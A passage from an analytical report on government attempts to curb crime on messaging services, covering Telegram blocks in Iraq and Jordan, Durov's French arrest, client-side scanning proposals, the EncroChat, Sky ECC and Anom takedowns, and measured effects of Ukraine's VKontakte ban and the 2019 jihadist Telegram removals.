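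The block had obvious weaknesses as a way of disrupting armed groups. Factions could still use WhatsApp or Signal for private conversations. Their public channels lost some readers, but VPN use reportedly rose by 1,200%, to 13 times its previous level, according to The New Region's *Iraq lifts restrictions on Telegram messenger service* (2026). Without knowing how many people used VPNs before the block, we can't tell what share of Telegram's roughly 16 million users in Iraq and the Kurdistan Region regained access.

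The block looked more effective as a way of bargaining. On 9 May the Communications and Media Commission, Iraq's regulator, announced that it was restoring the service because Telegram had promised to comply with rules on content, user protection and Iraqi law. The block had lasted about five weeks. Rudaw dates its start to 3 May, but reports from April show that it began a month earlier. A member of the parliamentary committee responsible for communications said that his committee had asked for the reasons and had still received no official answer. 964media reported that officials at a committee meeting four days before the announcement had also raised the idea of taxing social media platforms.

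The agreement held for six months. On 16 November the regulator blocked Telegram again, on the instructions of Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi. *Telegram Access Suspended in Iraq* (Lee, 2026) reports that the regulator said Telegram had neither dealt adequately with unlawful content nor cooperated with the authorities, and gave it 30 days to comply. The regulator cited extremism, incitement, hate speech, cybercrime and national security. It was unusually open about using the block as leverage. According to its statement, carried by the news agency AFP, the block was meant to oblige the company to review the Iraqi content on its service, prevent violations and cooperate with the regulator.

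Durov publicly refused two days later. According to Kommersant, he wrote that he was sorry for the Iraqi people but that Telegram would not censor free political speech, regardless of any requests. He gave no examples of what Iraq had wanted removed. Telegram can remove channels, and did so in 2023, so the disagreement this time is over which ones it should remove.

The political situation makes Durov's objection plausible. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that the block came during a confrontation between the government and pro-Iranian militias that refuse to disarm. Telegram is the main platform for many of Iraq's armed factions, but parties, news outlets and state institutions use it too. A request to take down incitement gives the government much more room to decide what counts than a request to take down a list of stolen identity documents, which is easy to define and hard to oppose.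 Some of the factions' channels may contain calls to violence, ordinary political argument and news on the same day.

It isn't clear why the promises Telegram made in May didn't last. Telegram may have broken them, or the government may have asked for more. The regulator described the promises only in general terms, so it is hard to check whether Telegram kept them. Telegram also risked little by breaking them, apart from another block.

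The latest block may also cover the Kurdistan Region, where the two earlier ones did not apply and Telegram kept working. On 22 November the region's transport and communications ministry passed Baghdad's decision on to internet providers there, according to Haberler's *Telegram'a 30 gün veren Irak'ın geçici kapatma kararı IKBY'de sağlayıcılara iletildi* (2026). This closes a way round the block. It also removes a comparison researchers could in principle have made between leaks or extortion complaints in the region and those elsewhere in Iraq, though the region differs from the rest of the country in many other ways. The company's 30 days end on 16 December 2026.

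### Jordan's ban without terms

Jordan blocked Telegram on the same day as Iraq, but did not publicly give the company a deadline or a list of things to change.

Jordan blocked Telegram shortly after two attacks. On 23 October gunmen killed nine people and injured more than 30 at a church, and on 5 November a man killed a security officer in Amman in what the government called a terrorist stabbing. Islamic State militants have used Telegram for years to issue statements, according to Reuters' *Jordan blocks Telegram app over national security concerns* (2026). The ban came a day after a court sentenced three men to death for the church attack.

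The order of events suggests a connection, but the government hasn't claimed one. Gornall (2026) notes in *Shooting the messenger* that officials have released no details of how the attackers communicated. If the attackers planned the killings in person or on WhatsApp, a ban on Telegram wouldn't have stopped them. A ban might still help prevent future attacks by reducing the number of people who come across the propaganda.

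Without stated terms, Jordan's ban gives Telegram little to respond to. Jordan may be negotiating in private, as governments often do. If it isn't, the ban has to be judged like the Russian and Iranian ones, by how many people stop using the service and what happens to recruitment.

### Durov's arrest in France

France put pressure on Telegram's owner, Pavel Durov, and did not block the service. On 24 August 2024 police arrested him at Le Bourget airport, near Paris. Four days later, investigating judges charged him with offences that included complicity in distributing child abuse images and in drug trafficking, and refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested. They also accused him of supplying encryption services without making the declaration that French law requires. The judges released him on bail of €5 million and barred him from leaving the country.

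Telegram replied that it obeyed European law and that it was absurd to hold a platform or its owner responsible for other people's abuse of it. Civil liberties groups worried about the precedent, particularly the charges about encryption. But the case was mainly about Telegram's alleged failure to answer the police. Answering would not have required the company to break any encryption, because it had its users' IP addresses and phone numbers.

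On 23 September 2024 Durov announced that Telegram had changed its terms. It would now give authorities the phone number and IP address of anyone who broke its rules, in response to a valid legal request. The previous privacy policy had mentioned such disclosures only for terrorism suspects.

Telegram publishes the number of requests for user data it grants through an automated account on its service. In France it granted 10 in the first half of 2024, 210 from July to September and 673 from October to December. The year's requests affected 2,072 users. In the United States it granted 14 in the first nine months, affecting 108 users, and 886 in the last three, bringing the year's total to 900 requests affecting 2,253 users.

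Durov maintained that little had changed. He said Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that European police had started sending more of their requests to the right address. Some figures support him. In India, Telegram granted 2,461 requests in the first quarter of 2024, 2,151 in the second and 2,380 in the third. Telegram was already cooperating routinely there when French police arrested him, and the arrest had no visible effect on that cooperation by the end of September.

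That explains some of the increase elsewhere, but probably not most of it. French and American police had investigated crimes on Telegram for years, and they are unlikely to have all found the correct email address in the same autumn. They may have stopped asking because they expected no answer, then started again when they heard about the arrest and the new terms. In that case both explanations are partly true, and the arrest still triggered the change.

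That December, Telegram also joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child abuse images online and shares digital fingerprints of them with companies. Telegram had declined to join for years. The fingerprints let it recognise known images in the public parts of its service.

The arrest therefore achieved more for investigators than any of the suspensions in Brazil or Iraq, and ordinary users never lost access. But Durov, who had not been convicted, could not leave France for months. The court let him travel from 2025, and he returned to Dubai. The method also depends on the owner entering the country and on trust in its courts. Russia has charged Durov as well, and few people who welcomed the French case would want Telegram to answer Russian requests as readily. The disclosure figures also don't show how many crimes the police solved with those disclosures.

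### Scanning messages before encryption

Britain, Sweden and the European Union have considered changes that end-to-end encrypted services would find much harder to accept. The most common idea is to look for child abuse images on the phone, before the app encrypts them. Engineers call this client-side scanning. For images that the police already know, it would work roughly like this:

1. Child-protection organisations turn each known image into a short number called a hash. The software is designed so that a resized or slightly altered copy gives nearly the same number.
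2. The messaging app receives the list of hashes, or a protected form of it.
3. When someone attaches a picture, the app calculates its hash and compares it with the list.
4. If there is no match, the app encrypts the picture and sends it as usual. If there is one, the app blocks the picture or reports the sender.

Companies already run the same comparison on their own servers for services whose messages they can read. They can also use machine-learning systems to look for new abuse images, or for conversations in which an adult is trying to gain a child's trust. The results are estimates, because there is no list to match against.

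### The child-protection case

Police depend heavily on these searches. In 2023 technology companies sent 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes them on to police around the world. British officials said at the time that police there were arresting about 800 suspects and protecting about 1,200 children each month in work that relied on such reports. A child abused at home often can't tell anyone, so a match on one old image that the abuser sent to someone else may be the only sign that reaches the police.

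In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law left companies unsure whether they could legally scan messages for child sexual abuse, and Facebook stopped scanning them there. Reports about the EU fell by more than half over the following months because much of the abuse was going undetected. Britain's National Crime Agency expected end-to-end encryption to have a similar effect, and estimated that about nine in ten referrals from Facebook Messenger would disappear once Meta encrypted it.

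The usual objection that offenders will move to another app is weaker for child sexual abuse images than for terrorism, because companies have found millions of these images on services whose users could have known that someone was looking. This supports the argument from defaults, which has its best evidence in child protection. Children whose abuse images circulate on a private app also never accepted its risks, unlike adults who choose to use it.

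Levy and Robinson, the GCHQ officials who had proposed adding a silent investigator to chats, published a paper on child safety in 2022. They accepted that scanning created risks but saw no reason why it couldn't be done safely in many situations. For example, to stop a government from slipping a political image into the list of images to scan for, a system could require several independent child-protection groups in different countries to confirm every entry.

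### The security researchers' reply

In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), 14 well-known computer security researchers argued that client-side scanning leaves encryption in place but defeats its purpose, because software controlled by someone other than the user inspects each message before it is encrypted. A police wiretap targets a suspect and usually needs a warrant, whereas a scanner in WhatsApp would inspect the messages of all its users, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

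They were especially concerned about how such a system could be used once it exists. The software compares numbers without identifying what the pictures show. The same app could look for a banned cartoon or a protest leaflet if somebody added it to the list, and a government that can require the scanner by law can also change the rules on who approves the entries. Levy and Robinson's safeguard would help against secret abuse of the system, but it would not stop a parliament from openly voting to extend it.

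Errors are a separate problem, and how common they are depends on what the scanner is looking for. As an invented example, suppose people send a billion pictures a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, shows abuse. Suppose a system for spotting new abuse images catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. It would find 900 abuse images but also flag about a million innocent pictures, such as holiday photographs and medical images, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

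Matching known images makes far fewer mistakes, so this objection is weaker against it. In 2021 Apple designed a version that would report an account only after about 30 matches, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year. But within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's phones and made harmless-looking pictures that gave the same hash as quite different ones. Someone could send such pictures to an enemy, or flood the system with false matches. Apple had planned a second check to catch these, but it dropped the project in December 2022 and later said that scanning private data would give attackers new ways in.

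Even under the present system, Germany's federal police judged that nearly half of the reports they received in 2024 concerned nothing illegal under German law. Around 100,000 reports did concern something illegal.

The researchers have the stronger argument about scanning for new images and conversations. The disagreement is closer on scanning for known images, where the technical errors look manageable and the question is mostly whether one trusts every future government with a scanner on every phone. An abuser who learns how the scanner works can also switch to an app without one, but Facebook's experience suggests that many wouldn't.

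### Britain's unused power

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report and consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate, and the government has to approve minimum standards of accuracy for the technology. The power covers terrorist material only when people post it publicly.

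The act doesn't mention breaking encryption. But a service that can't read its users' messages could obey such an order only by scanning them on the user's phone or by giving up end-to-end encryption, so the companies treated it as a threat to force one or the other.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in February 2023 that Signal would "absolutely, 100% walk" if the law forced it to weaken its privacy. The next month, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said WhatsApp would refuse to comply and would accept being blocked in Britain, as it was in Iran. He said about 98% of its users lived outside Britain and did not want a less secure product because of a British law.

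These threats were credible for different reasons. Signal sells nothing, and most of its users chose it for privacy, so staying on those terms would have hurt it more than leaving. WhatsApp had far more to lose in Britain, but a scanner in the British app would also affect anyone abroad who wrote to a British user. WhatsApp would also find it very hard to refuse India or Turkey what it had agreed to do for Britain.

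The government kept the power but backed away from using it. In September 2023, as the bill neared passage, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible and where the technology met the standards for accuracy. The companies presented this as a retreat, while ministers insisted that the bill hadn't changed. Both were right, since the wording of the power stayed the same but the government had admitted that no technology yet met its conditions. Ofcom began consulting on the standards in December 2024.

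Britain can still press Telegram over material the company can see. Ofcom has opened an investigation into Telegram over child sexual abuse, according to The Straits Times.

Apple partly carried out a threat of this kind in response to a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which lets the government secretly order a company to keep the ability to hand over data. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly used the act to demand access to Apple's end-to-end encrypted cloud backups, which can include copies of messages. Apple would not build a way in. In February it withdrew the encrypted backups from British customers, leaving them with a version that Apple can open when it receives a warrant.

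The American government objected, and its director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had dropped the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. The pressure worked to the extent that police with a warrant can get more from Apple in Britain than they could before. It also left British users with weaker protection against everyone else, while Apple kept the feature in other countries.

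### Sweden and the European Union

Sweden's justice ministry proposed requiring services such as Signal and WhatsApp to store messages and give them to the police and the security service on request. Criminal gangs in Sweden use messaging apps to recruit teenagers, some of them under 15, for shootings and bombings. The gangs often find recruits through open groups, then continue the conversation in private. The government hoped to bring the bill to parliament in time for a vote in March 2026.

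Whittaker told Swedish television in February 2025 that Signal would leave the country rather than comply. The Swedish armed forces also objected. They had recently told their staff to use Signal for calls and messages that weren't secret, and they warned the government that the proposal couldn't be carried out without creating weaknesses that others might exploit. Their objection was more awkward for the government than Signal's because they are responsible for defending the country against hostile powers.

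The proposal would also have done little about open groups that look for recruits, since police can already join them as they can any public channel. Access to stored messages would have helped more with finding the person who ordered a killing, provided that person stayed on a service that obeyed Swedish law.

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 went further than either country's. It would have let courts or other authorities order any messaging service to search for known and new child abuse images and for attempts to groom children, with no exception for end-to-end encryption. Critics called it "chat control". In November 2023 the European Parliament adopted a much narrower version, which limited the searches to suspects and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

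The member states' governments, which have to agree as well, had failed for three years to find a majority. Denmark tried again when it chaired their meetings in the second half of 2025, proposing a text that would have required scanning pictures and links on the phone. WhatsApp said this would still undermine end-to-end encryption, and Signal again said it would leave. Germany then announced that it would vote against the text, and its justice minister rejected suspicionless scanning of private messages. Without the votes it needed, Denmark removed the compulsory scanning. It is difficult to say how much Signal's warning contributed, since German politicians of several parties had opposed the plan for years.

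In November 2025 the governments agreed on a version that leaves scanning voluntary and requires services to assess and reduce the risk of abuse. Some researchers fear that regulators could use the duty to reduce risk to demand scans indirectly. This version was the governments' position for negotiations with the Parliament, and neither side's version ordered services to scan end-to-end encrypted messages.

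Companies need specific legal permission to scan people's messages voluntarily, because EU privacy law otherwise forbids it. A temporary exemption, introduced in 2021 after the fall in Facebook's reports, ran until 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two years. The exemption matters mainly to services that can read what their users send. It allows scanning but does not require it, so Signal and WhatsApp have no order to refuse.

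## EncroChat, Sky ECC and Anom: closing services sold to criminals

From 2018 to 2024, police in North America, Europe and Australia closed a series of services that sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, largely to drug traffickers, money launderers and other organised criminals. These services were much smaller than Telegram or WhatsApp and had few lawful users, whereas a ban on either of those affects millions of people who have done nothing wrong. If closing a messaging service can reduce crime, these closures should have reduced it.

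The closures were also far more complete than any national ban. Once the servers stopped, the phones couldn't be used for messaging in any country, even with a VPN. In the rough accounting above, almost no harm got past the block (e), so the uncertainty is how much moved elsewhere (d).

### What the customers bought

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, altered its phones' microphones, cameras, GPS and internet access. It charged $2,000 to $3,000 for six months, according to an FBI complaint summarised by Sophos News (2018). New customers needed an existing subscriber to vouch for them.

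EncroChat, which had many users in Europe, charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for six months of service with round-the-clock support. Users could enter a special PIN to erase everything on the phone, for example during an arrest, and the helpdesk could erase it remotely. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors across borders, gave these details in its announcement *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

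These sellers differed from Signal and WhatsApp more in helping customers destroy evidence than in their encryption. Phantom Secure guaranteed to wipe any phone that police seized, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Executive and Four Associates Indicted for Conspiring with Global Drug Traffickers* (2018). American prosecutors accused Sky Global, the Canadian company behind Sky ECC, of offering the same guarantee. They also alleged that after the Phantom Secure arrests the company adopted an "ask nothing/do nothing" policy so that it could deny knowing about its customers' crimes, according to the DEA's *Sky Global Executive and Associate Indicted for Providing Encrypted Communication Devices* (2021).

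Traffickers could easily afford these prices. *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, put the wholesale price of cocaine in Belgium in 2021 at €25,000 to €35,000 a kilogram. An EncroChat phone with six months of service cost at most a tenth as much as one kilogram. One Phantom Secure customer used six phones to arrange the transport of more than a ton of cocaine.

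Officials have sometimes implied that every customer was a criminal. Eurojust wrote that "approximately 170 000 criminals" used Sky ECC, but police had monitored only about 70,000 users, so they can't have known what the others were doing. An honest customer who wanted privacy could switch to Signal for free, so the closures harmed lawful users much less than a ban on a popular app would.

### From Phantom Secure to Matrix

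The arrest figures in this table cover very different periods, from a single day for Sky ECC to three years for EncroChat.

| Service | Closed | Reported size | Arrests announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | March 2018 | 10,000–20,000 phones | 1, the chief executive |
| EncroChat | June 2020 | 60,000 users | 6,558 by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | March 2021 | 170,000 users | about 80 on the first day |
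| Anom | June 2021 | 12,000 phones | 800 |
| Exclu | February 2023 | 3,000 users | 45 |
| Ghost | September 2024 | several thousand users | 51 |
| Matrix | December 2024 | 8,000 users | 3 |

Vincent Ramos, the chief executive of Phantom Secure, was the first company head the United States convicted of knowingly providing drug traffickers with encrypted communications. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $80 million. When he was sentenced, the U.S. Department of Justice estimated the company's size more conservatively, at a minimum of 7,000 phones.

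French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime. In spring 2020, French and Dutch police gained access to the messages and shared them with other countries. Britain's National Crime Agency monitored the messages for about two months. It estimated that 10,000 of the users were in the UK. EncroChat's owners warned customers in June, and Eurojust (2020) announced the operation on 2 July.

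Sky ECC was the largest of the services, carrying about three million messages a day. Police began reading some of these messages in mid-February 2021 and raided users' homes on 9 March. Three days later an American grand jury indicted Sky Global's chief executive, Jean-François Eap, and a former distributor. The indictment mentioned "at least 70,000" phones in use, so the figure of 170,000 users may be too high.

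By then the FBI was running its own service. Corder, Perry and Spagat reported that FBI agents had noticed Phantom Secure's customers moving to other networks and decided to create a network themselves instead of pursuing each new company. The service, Anom, launched in October 2019, and the FBI received a copy of every message. A six-month subscription cost €1,000 to €1,500 in Europe, according to the indictment quoted by the news site Vice.

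Criminals sold Anom phones for the FBI without knowing it, and told buyers that Anom was "designed by criminals for criminals". The U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* reports sales to more than 300 criminal groups. When the operation ended in June 2021, prosecutors charged 17 of the distributors with racketeering for selling the phones.

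Later services were smaller. Exclu had an estimated 3,000 users, according to Eurojust's *New strike against encrypted criminal communications with dismantling of Exclu tool* (2023). Eurojust's *51 arrests in wide-scale operation to take down encrypted communication platform* (2024) lists 51 arrests over Ghost, 38 of them in Australia. Matrix, which is unrelated to the open network of the same name that Element uses, admitted people only by invitation. TechRadar's *Police crack encrypted chat service MATRIX used by criminals* gives a price of €1,300 to €1,600.

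People still sell such phones. *Malaga spy-phone supplier and lorry driver arrested* (Díaz Alcalá, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Spanish police arrested a businessman in Malaga whom they accused of supplying the phones to a hashish network.

### What police gained by reading the messages

In most of these cases, police read customers' messages before the service closed. Only the closure resembles a ban, but most of the results officials publish come from reading the messages.

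By June 2023, EncroChat messages had led to 6,558 arrests, including those of 197 people whom the police classed as high-value targets. Courts had imposed prison sentences totalling 7,134 years. Investigators had seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine and seized or frozen almost €900 million. For Sky ECC, Collins and colleagues count 1,093 convictions in Belgium alone by March 2024.

TechRadar's *Europol mapped a criminal network by analyzing encrypted comms* describes a money-laundering investigation that still relied on Sky ECC messages more than four years after the service closed.

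Police also prevented violence by reading messages as people sent them. The FBI reported acting on more than 150 threats to life during the Anom operation. The Australian Federal Police (AFP) reported using its access to Ghost to intervene in about 50 threats to kill or harm people. These are the agencies' own counts, and some of the threats might not have been carried out even without police action.

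The police could gather new evidence from the service only while it stayed open, but they had reasons to close Anom. An FBI official said that many of the cases were ready and that it was time to take the suspects off the street. The operation was also at risk of exposure, because an anonymous blogger had written in March 2021 that Anom was sending data to unknown servers, according to Space War's *FBI phone app reaped secrets of global drug networks* (2021).

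A government that bans Telegram gets none of this evidence from private chats, and it may lose sight of public channels it used to follow. Phantom Secure is the closest case to a plain ban because the authorities seized its servers but did not announce that they had read its customers' messages on a large scale. An official at the New South Wales Crime Commission called the closure one of the most significant blows to organised crime in Australia, but he gave no figures. The FBI went on to create Anom, which suggests that its agents didn't think closing Phantom Secure was enough.

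### Objections in court

Defence lawyers in several countries objected that police had read the messages of every EncroChat user they could reach, without grounds for suspecting each person. They also complained that France kept its method secret, which made it hard to check whether the messages were complete and genuine.

Courts mostly allowed the evidence. English law generally bars prosecutors from using messages intercepted in transit, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the EncroChat messages were stored data, so the bar didn't apply. German courts also confirmed that prosecutors could use the messages, according to an article listed by Riehle (2023).

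The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the complaint about secrecy in April 2024. It held that prosecutors may obtain such evidence from another member state, but that a court must disregard it if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to decisively influence the findings.

The objection that police intercepted people's messages without suspecting them individually would be much stronger if the service were WhatsApp. A judge may accept that someone who pays €1,500 for a phone that erases itself on arrest is worth investigating, but almost everyone on WhatsApp is innocent. Closing the specialist services may have pushed criminals towards apps like WhatsApp, where police could not justify such an operation.

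### Where the customers went

Many EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC after June 2020, according to Eurojust (2021), which doesn't give a number. After Sky ECC closed, Anom's active users rose from 3,000 to 9,000 in less than three months. The Department of Justice called this exponential growth.

Anom grew rapidly, but its 6,000 new users can account for only a small share of Sky ECC's customers. Even if all of them came from Sky ECC, they made up only 3.5% of its 170,000 users, or about 9% if the true total was nearer 70,000. The others had to find an alternative, stop using encrypted phones or leave crime, and most seem unlikely to have left crime.

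The known specialist services that came later can't have absorbed them either. Exclu, Ghost and Matrix together probably had fewer than 20,000 users. Ghost had been available since about 2015, so anyone leaving the larger networks could have bought it, yet it had only 376 active phones in Australia when police closed it. A Europol official told Collins and colleagues that Ghost had four active users in Italy.

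Some customers may have joined networks that the police haven't found. Eurojust and Europol, which supported the operation against Matrix, say that criminals have scattered across different services. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* (2024) reports that they have turned to various less established or custom-built tools, some more secure than others. According to heise online's *International investigators take criminal communication platform Ghost offline*, they also use popular apps and avoid doing all their business on one platform. There are no public figures for how many moved to each kind of service.

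This scattering has made each police operation less productive. Investigators obtained about 115 million messages from EncroChat but 2.3 million from Matrix, which they found technically more complex than EncroChat.

Closing the services may also have made it harder for criminals to communicate securely. A supplier and a buyer who both had EncroChat could exchange usernames, but now they may have to agree on an app first. Some custom-built tools are probably less secure than the phones they replaced. Prosecutors hoped that revealing Anom would "shatter any confidence" in specialist phones, and the small size of the later services suggests that they partly succeeded.

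A trafficker who switches from one of these services to Signal still has strong encryption and attracts less attention, because millions of ordinary people use Signal. French police began investigating EncroChat because they kept finding its phones in raids.

### Cocaine and violence after Sky ECC

If losing these services had seriously hampered traffickers, cocaine might have become scarcer or more expensive. Collins and colleagues looked for such changes in Belgium and the Netherlands, which had more than a fifth of Sky ECC's users and Europe's two main ports of entry for cocaine. They compared homicides, seizures, prices, purity and drug residues in sewage before and after March 2021. They also compared the two countries with trends elsewhere in Europe and interviewed police and prosecutors.

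Cocaine did not become scarcer in Europe as a whole. Its wholesale price in Belgium fell to between €24,000 and €26,000 a kilogram by 2024. The share of samples tested by European drug-checking services that were at least 80% pure rose from 50% in early 2022 to 55% a year later. Cocaine residues in sewage, which reflect consumption, rose in 49 of 72 European cities in 2023.

The Low Countries differed somewhat, with residues falling in Brussels and Antwerp that year and remaining stable in Amsterdam and Eindhoven. Belgian customs seized 44 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, down from 121 tonnes in 2023. This drop is weak evidence of police success, because it came three years after Sky ECC closed and seizures had reached record levels in the meantime. The number of seizures rose slightly, from 123 to 134, while those of more than two tonnes fell from 13 to two. Traffickers seem to have divided their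 cocaine into smaller loads, and some moved to other ports. Spain, Sweden and Britain reported record seizures in 2024.

Cocaine seizures are a poor measure of the effect of closing a service, because they depend on what the police know. They can rise because more cocaine is arriving or because investigators have just read a billion messages that help them find it. Police seized 17 tonnes in Belgium through the Sky ECC operation, which shows how useful the messages were to them but not how losing the phones affected the criminals who used them.

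Violence did not fall either. Homicides stayed roughly level in the Netherlands, and killings in Belgium rose by 20% in 2022, though drug gangs were responsible for only a small share of them. Antwerp recorded 91 incidents of drug violence in the first 11 months of 2024, 30% more than in all of 2023.

Collins and colleagues conclude that the operation broke up the market and moved it around without shrinking it. They also suggest that the operation may have contributed to violence in Spain and Sweden as traffickers changed routes. The evidence for a link to violence is thin, since homicides in the Valencia region had been rising since 2015 and Swedish gang violence had been growing for a decade.

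The study can't isolate the effect of closure. Traffickers in Belgium and the Netherlands lost Sky ECC while police were arresting large numbers of them with evidence from it and the ports were tightening security. South American suppliers were sending more cocaine, so Europe might have had even more of it without the operation. But all these measures together didn't produce a lasting shortage, so the loss of the phones is unlikely to have had a large effect by itself.

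Vice's *The EncroChat Hack Was Hailed as a Major Coup Against Gangsters* argued that drugs were still plentiful in Europe afterwards. Police around the world used EncroChat messages to seize 103.5 tonnes of cocaine in three years, less than Belgian customs alone found in 2023.

Sky ECC might allow a better test. Police monitored about 70,000 of its users, while perhaps 100,000 others lost the service without having their own messages read in those weeks. Comparing the two groups' later criminal activity could help separate the effect of losing the phones from the effect of the evidence against their owners. The comparison would be difficult because the groups may have differed from the start, many unmonitored users had written to monitored ones, and police know far less about the users they did not monitor.

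## Ukraine's VKontakte ban and the 2019 Telegram removals: two measured effects

Researchers have measured the effects of a few other restrictions more directly. In 2017 Ukraine blocked the Russian social network VKontakte. The order had no force in Crimea, which Russia had annexed three years earlier, so a political scientist could compare users there with users under the ban. In November 2019 Telegram and Europol removed much of the Islamic State's network from Telegram, and three researchers tracked the channels that replaced it.

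Neither case was a ban on an end-to-end encrypted service. Both studies counted posts that the researchers could read, but on WhatsApp and Signal only the participants in a conversation can read its messages.

### VKontakte in Ukraine

President Petro Poroshenko announced the VKontakte ban on 15 May 2017 as part of sanctions against 468 Russian companies. The government wanted to curb Russian propaganda and stop Russia from spying on Ukrainians during the war in the east. Network operators had to block the site, but people could still legally reach it through a VPN.

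Golovchenko, in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022), measured activity by counting posts on users' VKontakte walls, the pages where their posts appear. He compared users in Crimea with users on the Ukrainian mainland within 50 km of the Crimean border. Activity in both groups had followed similar trends before the ban, so the change in Crimea shows roughly how mainland activity would have changed without the ban. As an invented example, if posting fell by 50% on the mainland and by 10% in Crimea over the same weeks, the ban would account for about 40 percentage points of the mainland drop.

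Golovchenko reported on The Journal of Politics Blog that at least 90% of the mainland users were still logging in a month or more after the ban, most likely through VPNs. The ban therefore failed to keep most of them off the site, but they posted far less each day. Users with strong ties to Russia cut back at least as much as the others, even though they had the most reason to resist.

A separate study, *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, found that a typical user went from one post every four days to one every ten. Users it classed as ideological went from 4 posts a day to 1.6. Both are falls of 60%, which fits Golovchenko's finding that political commitment made little difference.

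The same study found that the number of users fell by two thirds, which seems to conflict with 90% still logging in. The two figures probably measure different things, since someone who logs in once a month and never posts may count as a user in one study but not in the other.

Ideological groups on VKontakte were as active after the ban as before. Most pro-Ukrainian groups had left, so those who stayed increasingly posted to people who agreed with them. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) describes the remaining users as more closely connected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian. Far fewer Ukrainians came across Russian propaganda on VKontakte, but those who did saw little to contradict it. Neither study measured whether opinions changed.

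Facebook stayed legal, so people who gave up VKontakte could switch to a similar service. This suited the government, which objected to Russian control of VKontakte rather than to social networks in general.

Golovchenko's comparison has some weaknesses. People living just outside Crimea may not behave like people in Kyiv. Crimeans with friends on the mainland may also have posted less once those friends became less active, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

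### Why a few seconds' delay cuts use

A VPN added only a few seconds to each login. Golovchenko thinks this was enough to discourage use because people mostly use social networks out of habit and for entertainment, so extra effort affects their behavior more than politics does.

Someone who opens an app 20 times a day to check for anything new gets very little from each visit, so a small nuisance is enough to prevent most of those visits. They keep the account and the VPN for the visits that matter to them. When their friends also visit less often, there is less to read, which gives them another reason not to open the app. Telegram followed a similar pattern in Russia in 2026, when its daily reach fell far more steeply than its monthly audience.

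Golovchenko lists three conditions for a ban of this kind to work: it must noticeably slow the connection, users must have a similar service that is still legal, and the banned service must already be well known. He doesn't explain the last condition in his summary, but banning an obscure service could well draw attention to it. In March 2022, the University of Copenhagen (2022) quoted his prediction that a Russian ban on Facebook would "in all likelihood be successful" from the government's point of view.

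Banning an encrypted messenger could reduce its use by more or less than the ban on VKontakte did. People have a stronger reason to open a VPN for a message from their mother than for an acquaintance's holiday photographs, but a call only gets through if the other person is connected at the same time. Golovchenko's count of wall posts also doesn't include private messages, so it can't show whether friends kept writing to each other on VKontakte.

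### The removals of November 2019

The Islamic State moved its whole media operation to Telegram at the end of 2015, according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, and thousands of supporters followed. Europol organised two "Action Days" against jihadist networks on Telegram, in October 2018 and on 21 and 22 November 2019.

Amarasingam, Maher and Winter collected 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. They tracked how many channels supporters created after each operation, how long the channels lasted and how often they posted. They also counted links to other platforms, which show where a network is trying to send its audience. ICSR's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) summarises the results.

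| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Jihadist posts on Telegram | modest effect | large, lasting fall |
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |
| Links to other platforms | rose | fell sharply |

After the second operation, supporters opened almost nine times as many channels and posted in them 12 times as often, presumably because they expected to lose them. On these averages, a channel from 2019 still published fewer posts in its life, about 800 (14 days × 56.8 posts a day) compared with about 1,400 for one from 2018 (302 days × 4.6). Followers also had to find a new channel every two weeks, and some presumably failed to each time.

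The researchers attribute the difference to the removals continuing after the Action Day in 2019. The Islamic State's supporters made copies of removed channels, but the network still shrank, which bears on India's argument in 2026 that removing channels doesn't work because copies appear. However, sustained pressure takes months, and India had only days left before its exam.

The study has no comparison group, so other events could have contributed to the drop. The Islamic State had lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019 and its leader in October. National police forces also took action offline as part of the November operation. The removals were probably the main cause, since the drop came so soon after them. But the study can't separate their effect from that of the police work.

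### Where the supporters went

After November 2019, jihadists tried Twitter, Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger. The Counter Extremism Project's *Neo-Nazis Group The Base Issues Threats Against Journalists* reports that TamTam and Hoop began deleting the new channels in early December.

The researchers found the links to other platforms in Telegram posts, so removing the posts also removed the links. The fall in links therefore doesn't show that fewer people wanted to leave Telegram. Supporters who exchanged new addresses privately would not appear in the data.

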